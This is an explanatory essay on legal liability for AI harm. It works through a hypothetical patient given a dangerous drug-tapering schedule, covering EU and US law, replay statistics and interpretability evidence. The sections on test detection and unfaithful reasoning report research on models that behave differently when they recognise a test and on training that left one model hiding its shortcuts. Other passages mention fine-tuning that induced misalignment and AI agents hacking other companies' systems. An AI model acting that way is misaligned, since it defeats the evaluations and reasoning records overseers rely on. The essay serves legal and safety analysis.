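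The European Commission rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof in 2022 because it feared that companies would take fewer risks on new technology. It called rebuttable presumptions "the least interventionist tool". In the 233 responses to its consultation, consumer groups, citizens and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially small ones, were more supportive of making proof easier, though they warned against shifting the burden completely.

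### What judges can already infer

A more conservative argument is that judges can draw most of these inferences without new legislation. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), the vaccine case, judges could rely on circumstantial evidence, including the short time between the injections and the first symptoms, the absence of a family history of the disease, and a significant number of reported cases. They could find a defect and a causal link if the vaccine was the most plausible explanation. The patient has better evidence, because doctors already accept that her kind of injury can follow from abrupt withdrawal.

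*Boston Scientific* (2015) makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A manufacturer had found that some of its pacemakers might fail early, and health insurers sued over the cost of replacing them. The Court of Justice held that judges could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. Apps that run on the same model version also share any fault in it, so evidence about one person's app should count for another's.

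These cases leave gaps that the withdrawn proposal was meant to fill. They don't cover a negligence claim against the clinic, and they allow courts to draw inferences but don't require it. The family in *Sanofi Pasteur* won the point of law but lost the case. In October 2017 France's Court of Cassation let the rejection of their claim stand because the lower court had weighed the evidence and found it insufficient. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in the case also barred automatic presumptions of causation under the 1985 directive, so it took legislation, Article 10, to introduce them.

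### Strict liability and its opponents

Many critics of the withdrawn proposal thought it too weak. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, objected in 2022 that people would still have to prove the fault of companies that held all the evidence. The Parliament had asked for more in a 2020 resolution, which proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, compulsory insurance, and compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. Axel Voss, the German conservative who drafted that resolution and later led the Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive, criticised the withdrawal because he thought it favoured large technology companies and left everyone else with legal uncertainty.

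Centre-right MEPs disagree about whether AI needs more regulation. In the October debate, the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said that Socialists and Greens who wanted more regulation were living on a different planet, and that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Voss, who belongs to the same political group, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing and liability requirements in that debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Voss was among several MEPs who see gaps in the law after recent incidents in which companies' experiments caused harm.

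The Commission itself identified a weakness in Kokalari's argument when it wrote, in the second recital of its withdrawn proposal, that the AI Act's requirements "do not provide individual relief" to people harmed by AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, similarly argues that fines punish a company without compensating anyone. A better argument that the proposal was redundant is that the Product Liability Directive already covers physical injury, and a second directive would have added a complicated set of exceptions for the remaining claims. Kosma Złotowski, who prepared an opinion on the proposal for the Parliament's internal market committee, called it premature and unnecessary in early 2025. He was largely right about the patient's claim against the application maker, but no replacement exists at EU level for her claim against the clinic, or for people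 who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss.

People who want strict liability disagree about who should bear it. The Future of Life Institute wants it for general-purpose systems. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who wrote an impact assessment for the Parliament's research service in 2024, wanted to extend the proposal to general-purpose and other "high-impact" systems, combine fault-based with strict liability, and turn the proposal into a regulation on software. A regulation applies directly, which would have avoided delays like Austria's. Andrea Bertolini was more critical of the proposal in his July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. He argued that rules on proof alone would leave 27 national systems in place, and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator who answers to the victim.

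With a single liable operator, the patient would not have to choose among four defendants or prove a defect, but she would still have to link the app to her seizure. If the app did not count as high-risk, Bertolini's scheme would not help her, whereas strict liability for general-purpose systems might. That version would also give her the defendant most likely to be able to pay. The provider would object that it must pay for dangers that the modifier and the application maker added. It could try to recover the money from them, raise its prices or refuse medical customers, but refusing those customers would also deprive other patients of useful products.

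Others want tort law to play a smaller part. Dean Ball, an American policy writer and former White House adviser, has proposed that developers who submit to certification by private bodies should be protected from tort claims over what other people do with their models. He thinks litigation is too unpredictable a way to govern the technology. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their model to serve a client, provided the developers publish enough about how the model works and where it fails. If a nurse at the clinic had copied the six-day schedule from a chatbot and handed it to the patient, the patient could sue only the clinic. That may be fair if the nurse could easily have recognised the error, but it is much less fair if the developer had test results that the nurse never saw. The scheme's fairness therefore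 depends on how complete the published information is.

### Proposals in the United States

American law has a rough counterpart to the "obvious malfunction" rule. Under section 3 of the Restatement (Third) on products, a jury may infer that a product was defective if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes alone don't explain it. Neither this rule nor any federal statute creates a general presumption against AI companies, and several legislators have tried to change that.

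Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 of 2025, which did not pass that year, would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, where a human who behaved as the model did would have committed a tort or a crime. Many torts and crimes require a state of mind, such as intent, and there is no accepted way to prove what a model intended. The bill therefore required courts to presume that the model had the required mental state unless the developer rebutted it. This presumption is defensible because without it the claimant would lose on a question that neither side can answer. The bill also excluded conduct that the user or an intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated.

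It would not have helped the patient, since she was using the app herself. It probably would not have helped Vandana Joshi, the widow in the Florida State University case, either, because although her husband was not a user, the gunman had asked for the answers he got.

Proposals in Congress also focus on third parties harmed by AI. Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, which proposes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's draft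 CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

These bills respond to a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A hacked company is a sympathetic claimant, and it has no contract that a defendant could use against it. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated liability rules for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. This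 does little for a person who asked a chatbot a question and followed the answer. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would cover her by classifying AI systems as products and creating a federal product liability claim.

Federal law could also take rights away. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September 2026 Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a clause overriding state AI laws. If such a clause also displaced state negligence and product liability law, the patient would lose the claims she now has, and a federal duty of care would help her only if she could sue to enforce it.

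The American Law Institute may influence her case more than Congress does. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, mainly for physical harm, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. He had co-written a comparative study that the European Commission used for its 2022 proposal. The Institute's principles will not be binding, but American judges developed much of product liability law themselves, and a state court could adopt a presumption from the Institute's work without waiting for a legislature.

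## What re-running the model can prove

Some of the evidence the patient needs doesn't require anyone to explain how a language model works. If she has the log of her conversation, and the companies still have the versions involved, an expert can run a *replay test* by sending her question to the app several hundred more times and counting the dangerous schedules. In a *substitution test*, the expert changes one stage of the supply chain at a time and counts again.

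The settings have to match the original, including how randomly the model chooses its words. An expert who turns the randomness off to get a repeatable answer is no longer testing the app the patient used. The expert can then swap the fine-tuned model for the model it was fine-tuned from, or remove the app's instructions or its store of leaflets. If removing one leaflet almost eliminates the dangerous schedules, that leaflet probably contributed to them. Removing the instructions is a cruder comparison because nobody would sell the app without any, so the expert should also try instructions that a careful maker would have written.

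### Four hundred runs at each stage

Suppose the expert runs the patient's question 400 times at each of three stages.

| Stage | Dangerous schedules | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 8 | 2% | 1.0–3.9% |
| Finished app | 20 | 5% | 3.3–7.6% |

The last column gives the *Wilson interval*, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. If experts repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

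(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small counts. For the original model, it gives a lower bound below zero.

The application maker's lawyer might point out that the last two intervals overlap, between 3.3 and 3.9 percent, and conclude that the app may have added no danger. That is a mistake. For the two true rates to be equal, one measurement would have to be too low and the other too high, which is less likely than either error alone. The expert should compare the two rates directly. Together, the two stages produced 28 dangerous schedules in 800 runs, or 3.5 percent, so

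z = (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.3

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. If the app made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one test in 50. (It does not follow that the app is 98 percent likely to have raised the risk, though somebody in the courtroom will probably say so.)

The same calculation for the fine-tuning, with 2 and 8 dangerous schedules, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual scientific threshold of 0.05. That threshold is not a legal standard, and more runs cost little. If the rates stay the same over 1,000 runs each, the p-value falls to about 0.003. A court should therefore be suspicious if an expert on either side stopped at a number of runs that favored that side.

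Some courts ask whether a stage more than doubled the risk. The finished app's rate is 2.5 times the fine-tuned model's, but with 400 runs of each, the 95 percent interval for that ratio is about 1.1 to 5.6. The expert would need about 5,250 runs of each to bring the lower end above 2. A court that decides on the balance of probabilities need not require that many runs, because 2.5 is still the best estimate.

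The expert can also measure how often the app's runs are dangerous on the original model, which a court needs to know to divide responsibility fairly. If 5 of 400 runs are dangerous, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.5 to 2.9 percent. The app therefore probably doesn't add the same 3 points to every model's rate, because the rate on the original model would then be 3.5 percent.

Suppose the provider runs the question 1,000 times and gets no dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent only when r is above about 0.3 percent. Under a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n after n runs without a failure. If 1,000 people a week ask about stopping anti-seizure drugs, a rate of 0.3 percent means three dangerous schedules a week. The provider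 would need 300,000 runs without a dangerous answer to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.

### A higher risk and a single answer

A substitution test can prove that the fine-tuning or the app made dangerous schedules more common. It cannot prove why the patient's own run went wrong, because counting dangerous schedules doesn't show whether hers was one that the fine-tuned model would have produced anyway. It also cannot establish what she would have done with a different answer.

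Without a log, the expert also has to guess what the user asked. Doctors in Seattle treated a man for bromide poisoning after he had apparently asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. In their case report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, they say they had no access to his conversation and did not know whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, and according to Firstpost, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. This makes it more plausible that he got the idea from ChatGPT. But they could not tell from one answer how often ChatGPT would suggest bromide, and they may have tested the wrong version.

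### When the replay differs from the original

If the provider has retired the version that answered the patient, or changed it without changing its name, good results on the current version are weak evidence about the old one. Even with the right version, an expert may lack something the app used, such as its memory of earlier chats or the leaflets it retrieved that day.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such differences can matter. They used replays to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while behaving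 as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

They traced most of that error to differences between the replay environment and the real one by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the results with what it had produced in real use. The patient's expert could run the same check with other patients' questions. If 5 percent of the logged answers contain dangerous schedules but only 1 percent of the replayed answers do, the replay is leaving out something about real use that affects how often the model gives them.

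Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. An expert therefore needs the model's settings from the day of the conversation as well as its name.

Replays are even harder in the suicide cases, where people talked to a chatbot for months. If the model writes a different reply, the user's next logged message may no longer make sense. An expert can test individual replies but cannot reconstruct how the whole conversation would have gone.

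### Models that detect a test

Models can often distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

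Re-running a model could mismeasure how dangerous it is if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The measured danger could be too low if the model gives safer answers under test. It could also be too high, since *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. A study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models which mention being tested look safer than they are, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.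 But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. The same paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

A court can avoid much of this problem by preferring replays of real conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify several kinds of transcript. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of ordinary tests as tests, often from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labeled only 5.12 percent of replays as tests, close to the 5.38 percent for real conversations. OpenAI was studying its own model, and the real conversations did not include API traffic, which the clinic's app would probably generate. Even so, the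 gap between ordinary tests and replays is very large.

In an extreme case, the app would give a dangerous schedule 5 percent of the time in real use and never when the model detects a test. If the model recognizes 5 percent of replays as tests, the expert will find about 19 dangerous schedules in 400 runs. If it recognizes 99 percent of exam-style questions as tests, the expert will find about one dangerous schedule in 2,000 runs. A high score on a medical exam may therefore be much weaker evidence for the provider's defense than the replay is for the patient's claim.

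Substitution is more complicated when the conversation has several turns, because the new model has to continue from another model's replies. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. The effect persisted even when the model under test rewrote the last nine messages. The patient asked a single question, so this should not affect her case much.

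### Choosing the questions and grading the answers

An expert who tries enough questions will eventually find one that gives the desired result. If two stages are equally dangerous and an expert compares them using 20 independent sets of questions, the probability that at least one comparison gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. OpenAI made a related complaint in February 2024, when it told the court in the New York Times case that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. A result that takes so many attempts can prove that a failure is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often users encounter it.

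Hard questions can also mislead people who choose them for good reasons. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed substantially from one model to the next. Results on those prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven cases, about what chance would produce, while replays of ordinary conversations correctly predicted it in 12. The patient's expert should therefore start with her exact words, then add a random sample of other patients' questions about stopping the same drugs.

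Somebody also has to decide which schedules are dangerous. Six days is an easy case, but neurologists might disagree about three weeks. If the expert uses another model to grade the answers, and that model wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones, it adds about eight false alarms at each stage. The counts of 2, 8 and 20 become roughly 10, 16 and 28. The finished app then looks only about 1.7 times as dangerous as the fine-tuned model, instead of 2.5 times, and the patient could fail a test that requires a doubled risk.

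Ideally, neurologists would grade the answers without knowing which stage produced them. Both sides should also settle the questions, the number of runs and the definition of "dangerous" before anyone sees a result. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules before they looked at the real-world results for GPT-5.4. Afterwards they found that they had entered one earlier rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error favoured their own method, and they disclosed and corrected it.

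### The Trivago case

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, has won a case using statistical evidence about an algorithm's behaviour. Trivago, a hotel comparison website, advertised that it helped people find their ideal hotel "for the best price". For each hotel, it displayed one offer far more prominently than the rest. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers, and the algorithm that chose the prominent offer took their bids into account.

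In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), both sides called computer scientists. The ACCC's expert, Victor Bajanov, had documents on the algorithm, and data for four cities on three dates. At first he did not have the weight given to each factor, so he reverse-engineered the scoring. He and Trivago's expert, David Parkes of Harvard, agreed on the most damaging figure, that the prominent offer was not the cheapest in 66.8 percent of listings. They also agreed that when the algorithm passed over the cheapest offer, a difference in the bids explained the choice more than any other factor.

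Bajanov and Parkes disagreed about which factor mattered most overall. Bajanov analysed the choices the algorithm had made and gave the bid a relative importance of 53 to 59 percent, and the room price about 1 percent. Parkes changed the inputs to see how the choice changed, much as in a substitution test, and put the price at 45 to 60 percent and the bid at 34 to 45 percent. He compared the offers to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. Someone who looked only at which apartments people rented might conclude that sunlight mattered and price did not.

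Justice Moshinsky did not choose between the methods, because they measured different things and both results could help him. Even on Parkes's figures, the bid was a very significant factor. The experts in the clinic case could disagree in the same way if one counted dangerous schedules in the logs and the other swapped models. Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell argue that explanations of AI systems in injury cases should fit the elements of the legal claim (ADM+S's *ACM FAccT 2022*). A judge could use that principle to decide what each result can help prove.

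Trivago lost, and the Federal Court of Australia dismissed its appeal. In 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million in penalties (ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*). Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* reasonably presents the case as encouraging, because the ACCC's expert produced compelling evidence without full access to the system. But he still had documents and data that an outsider would not have. The ACCC also had an easier case to prove than the patient does. It had to show that Trivago misled consumers, and a rate across many listings was excellent evidence of that. It did not have to prove why any particular traveller had paid too much.

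Trivago also weakened its defence by calling none of its employees as witnesses. It had told booking sites and the ACCC that one input, the "landing page score", measured the quality of a booking site's page. Neither expert had been able to examine how Trivago calculated the score, and the judge refused to accept that it worked as described. A court could likewise refuse to accept an application maker's written description of its safety filter if no witness or test supports it.

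## Whether interpretability can supply the evidence courts need

Running the app again can show how often it writes dangerous schedules, but not why it wrote one for this patient. *Interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and some lawyers hope it can provide that missing explanation. A court might want to know three things, and different methods are relevant to each.

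| Question | Methods | What the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this answer? | Circuit tracing; the model's written reasoning | The model's weights, the exact conversation and any stored reasoning |
| Which stage put the tendency there? | Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning; training-data attribution | Both versions of the model, and the training data |
| Could the company have known? | The same methods, applied to what the company had before the injury | Earlier versions, and the company's test and monitoring records |

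### Features and circuit tracing

A language model turns each word fragment of a conversation into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. It recalculates them layer by layer until it can give every possible next fragment a probability. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations x as a sum of *features*:

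x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the whole list, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training pushes most f values to zero, and many of the remaining features match a concept such as a city or a disease.

*Circuit tracing* connects the features to each other. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, builds a "replacement model" by substituting a more interpretable component for parts of the original. Researchers then draw an *attribution graph* for a given prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word, and its weighted arrows represent how much each node contributes to another (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026).

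Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this with an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and watching the output. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

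The patient's expert could do the same at the point where the fine-tuned model wrote "six days". Suppose the graph runs through a feature that is usually active in text about finishing a course of antibiotics, and setting that feature to zero lowers the probability of "six" from 30 to 3 percent. The model then seems to have handled an epilepsy drug like an antibiotic. The expert should also switch off some unrelated features of similar strength, because disturbing a model almost anywhere can change its answer.

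Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A satisfying account can still be wrong, so this figure isn't an accuracy rate. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement model for an 18-layer language model picked the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Researchers make each graph's output match by adding correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also hold the model's *attention* fixed, which is the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on, so the graph can't explain why the model drew on one leaflet and ignored another.

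Newer work has made the method less dependent on the person using it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, note that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people's ad-hoc reading of each feature. Their system groups features automatically and has a language model write and score a description of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), and researchers could steer the model by changing those groups. This is close to what the patient's expert wants to do, although Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and the patient asked an ordinary question rather than using a jailbreak.

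Better research results don't always give a court the figure it needs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method for tracing answers back to parts of the input. On two sets of questions, the method beat a simpler one in all 40 tests, by 11 percent on average. That is a good reason to prefer the new method, but it doesn't show how often the method picks out the wrong passage.

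### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether the modifier introduced the tendency, an expert can run the same questions through the original and fine-tuned models and look for features whose activity has changed. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately wrong advice in fields such as health, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Then they ranked its features by how much more active they had become. Strengthening the most influential feature, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour.

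Suppose a feature for abrupt withdrawal is five times as active in the clinic's fine-tuned model as in the original, and the rate of dangerous schedules has risen from 0.5 to 2 percent. If the expert returns the feature to its original level and the rate falls to 0.6 percent, the change in that feature accounts for 1.4 of the 1.5 percentage points, or about 93 percent of the increase.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that an expert can read without the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few words of unrelated text. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these differences was much better at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning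 than one that could only ask the model questions. But the traces faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, which many companies already do.

A mistake here could shift blame from one company to another. Some experts compare two models using a *crosscoder*, a network that learns a shared set of features for both. Minder and colleagues showed in another 2025 paper that the standard version can label a feature as new in the fine-tuned model when the original already had it. In the clinic case, the modifier would then be blamed for something the model provider had built. The original model's error rate is a useful check, because if that model already gives dangerous schedules, some of the tendency existed before fine-tuning.

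### Training-data attribution

*Training-data attribution* estimates which training examples made an output more likely. The ideal test is to delete an example, train the model again and see what changes. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. If the model learned from N examples, removing example z changes its loss on an output q by about

(1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L is low when the model assigns an output high probability. The gradient ∇L contains the loss's slope with respect to each parameter, and H, the *Hessian*, contains the curvature of the average training loss. If q is the six-day schedule and the result is positive, removing z would make the schedule less likely.

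For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, learns the normal length of a taper from five examples of 60, 55, 50, 45 and 6 days, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² for each example y. Training sets θ to the average, 43.2 days. For the six-day example, the gradient is 43.2 − 6 = 37.2 and H is 1, so removing it is predicted to raise θ by 37.2 ÷ 5 = 7.4 days. Retraining on the other four examples raises θ by 9.3 days, to 52.5. The estimate has the right direction but is a fifth too small.

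That error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but large models introduce worse ones. With 100 billion parameters, H has 10²² entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To do so, they treated layers as independent, split each layer's part of H into two small factors and ignored the attention layers. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, but large models don't reach one.

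Researchers check these estimates by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted results with the real ones. A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly. In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom report that existing methods' predictions often correlate only weakly with the real results in large models. Their method differentiates through the entire training run and scored above 0.9 when they removed a small part of the data. It takes a lot of computation for each output it explains. It also needs the original data, code and order of examples. A modifier might have kept these records for a small fine-tuning run, but a claimant probably couldn't get them for a run on trillions of words.

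The training text that most influenced a model's answer may also contain nothing about the matter in dispute. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google traced facts through the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their attribution method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. A lawyer who expects a document recommending six-day withdrawals might instead get texts about antibiotics and short courses of steroids.

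For the fine-tuning stage, the patient may not need an estimate, because an expert could retrain the model without the suspect examples, repeat this several times to allow for chance, and compare the rates of dangerous schedules. The hypothetical modifier's run took about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 62 hours. Renting the chip for that long would probably cost a few hundred euros. Influence functions would still help the expert choose which examples to leave out.

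### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and lawyers will find this text much easier to use than an attribution graph. If the stored reasoning contained the sentence "the leaflet recommends six days", the application maker would have to explain it. However, the reasoning is also model output, and it can leave out what actually determined the answer.

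In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, and picked out cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

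These hints were designed to tempt the models, and ordinary questions produce lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first, and counted the pairs where a model justified the same answer to both. The rates ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. But the test catches only contradictions, so it would miss a model that was consistently wrong for an unstated reason.

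Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a bad leaflet caused the patient's schedule, and that the leaflet appears in the model's reasoning 25 percent of the time when it was the cause and 2 percent when it wasn't. If the leaflet appears, the probability that it was the cause rises to 0.25 ÷ 0.27, or about 93 percent, but if it doesn't appear, the probability falls only to 0.75 ÷ 1.73, or about 43 percent. A court should therefore give some weight to a cause that appears in the reasoning and very little to the absence of one.

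Training can make the record even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

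The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it still matters to what a company could have known, because a provider that trains this way gets cleaner logs without safer behaviour. A claimant who receives stored reasoning with no sign of trouble should ask whether the provider ever rewarded or penalised its model for what it wrote there. The application maker may also never have had the full text, since several providers give their customers only a summary.

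### Expert evidence in American courts

In federal court, expert testimony about any of these methods must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule's text has required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Courts judge reliability using the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. Circuit tracing satisfies some of these factors better than others.

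| *Daubert* factor | Circuit tracing in the clinic case |
|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes. An expert can switch off a feature and see whether the dangerous schedule becomes less likely |
| Peer review and publication | Partly. Anthropic published the main papers on its own website, and outside researchers have since used and extended the method |
| Known error rate | No. Insight on a quarter of prompts does not establish how often an account is wrong |
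| Standards for using it | Few. Experts choose which features to keep and how to name them |
| General acceptance | Researchers accept it as a way to form hypotheses, but not as proof of what caused a single answer |

The lack of standards would come up in cross-examination. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained the same kind of feature-finding network several times on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. They report that only about 30 percent of the features appeared in different runs. Two honest experts could therefore give the court different lists of the same model's features.

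The factors are flexible, so a judge can accept part of the method and reject the rest. The intervention result is much easier to defend than the story about antibiotics, because an expert can repeat the intervention, report its error and let the other side try it. The patient's expert would be sensible to present the graph only as how she chose which feature to test. Even the intervention result might fail in state courts that still use the *Frye* test of general acceptance, including New York's.

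Rule 702 covers AI tools only when an expert relies on them. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin identifies a gap when other witnesses repeat what an AI told them. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The patient's lawyer might likewise try to have a paralegal read out an automatically generated description of an attribution graph.

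The federal courts' advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the current draft, someone who offers AI output without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standards, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May not to move the rule forward for now (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*), and in June the committee above it agreed (Proskauer). A symposium on whether the rule is needed is scheduled for October, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants.

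Bellin's abstract treats the proposal as dead, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee is still formally studying it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for at least three years.

Rule 707 would not keep the patient's screenshot out of court, because she offers the schedule as the cause of her injury, not as sound medical opinion. The draft note accompanying the rule says courts should usually reject the output of a process nobody can explain. But the side offering the output can overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. If measured performance can replace an explanation when AI supplies evidence, it is hard to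 see why a claimant should always need an explanation when AI causes an injury.

### Expert evidence in European courts

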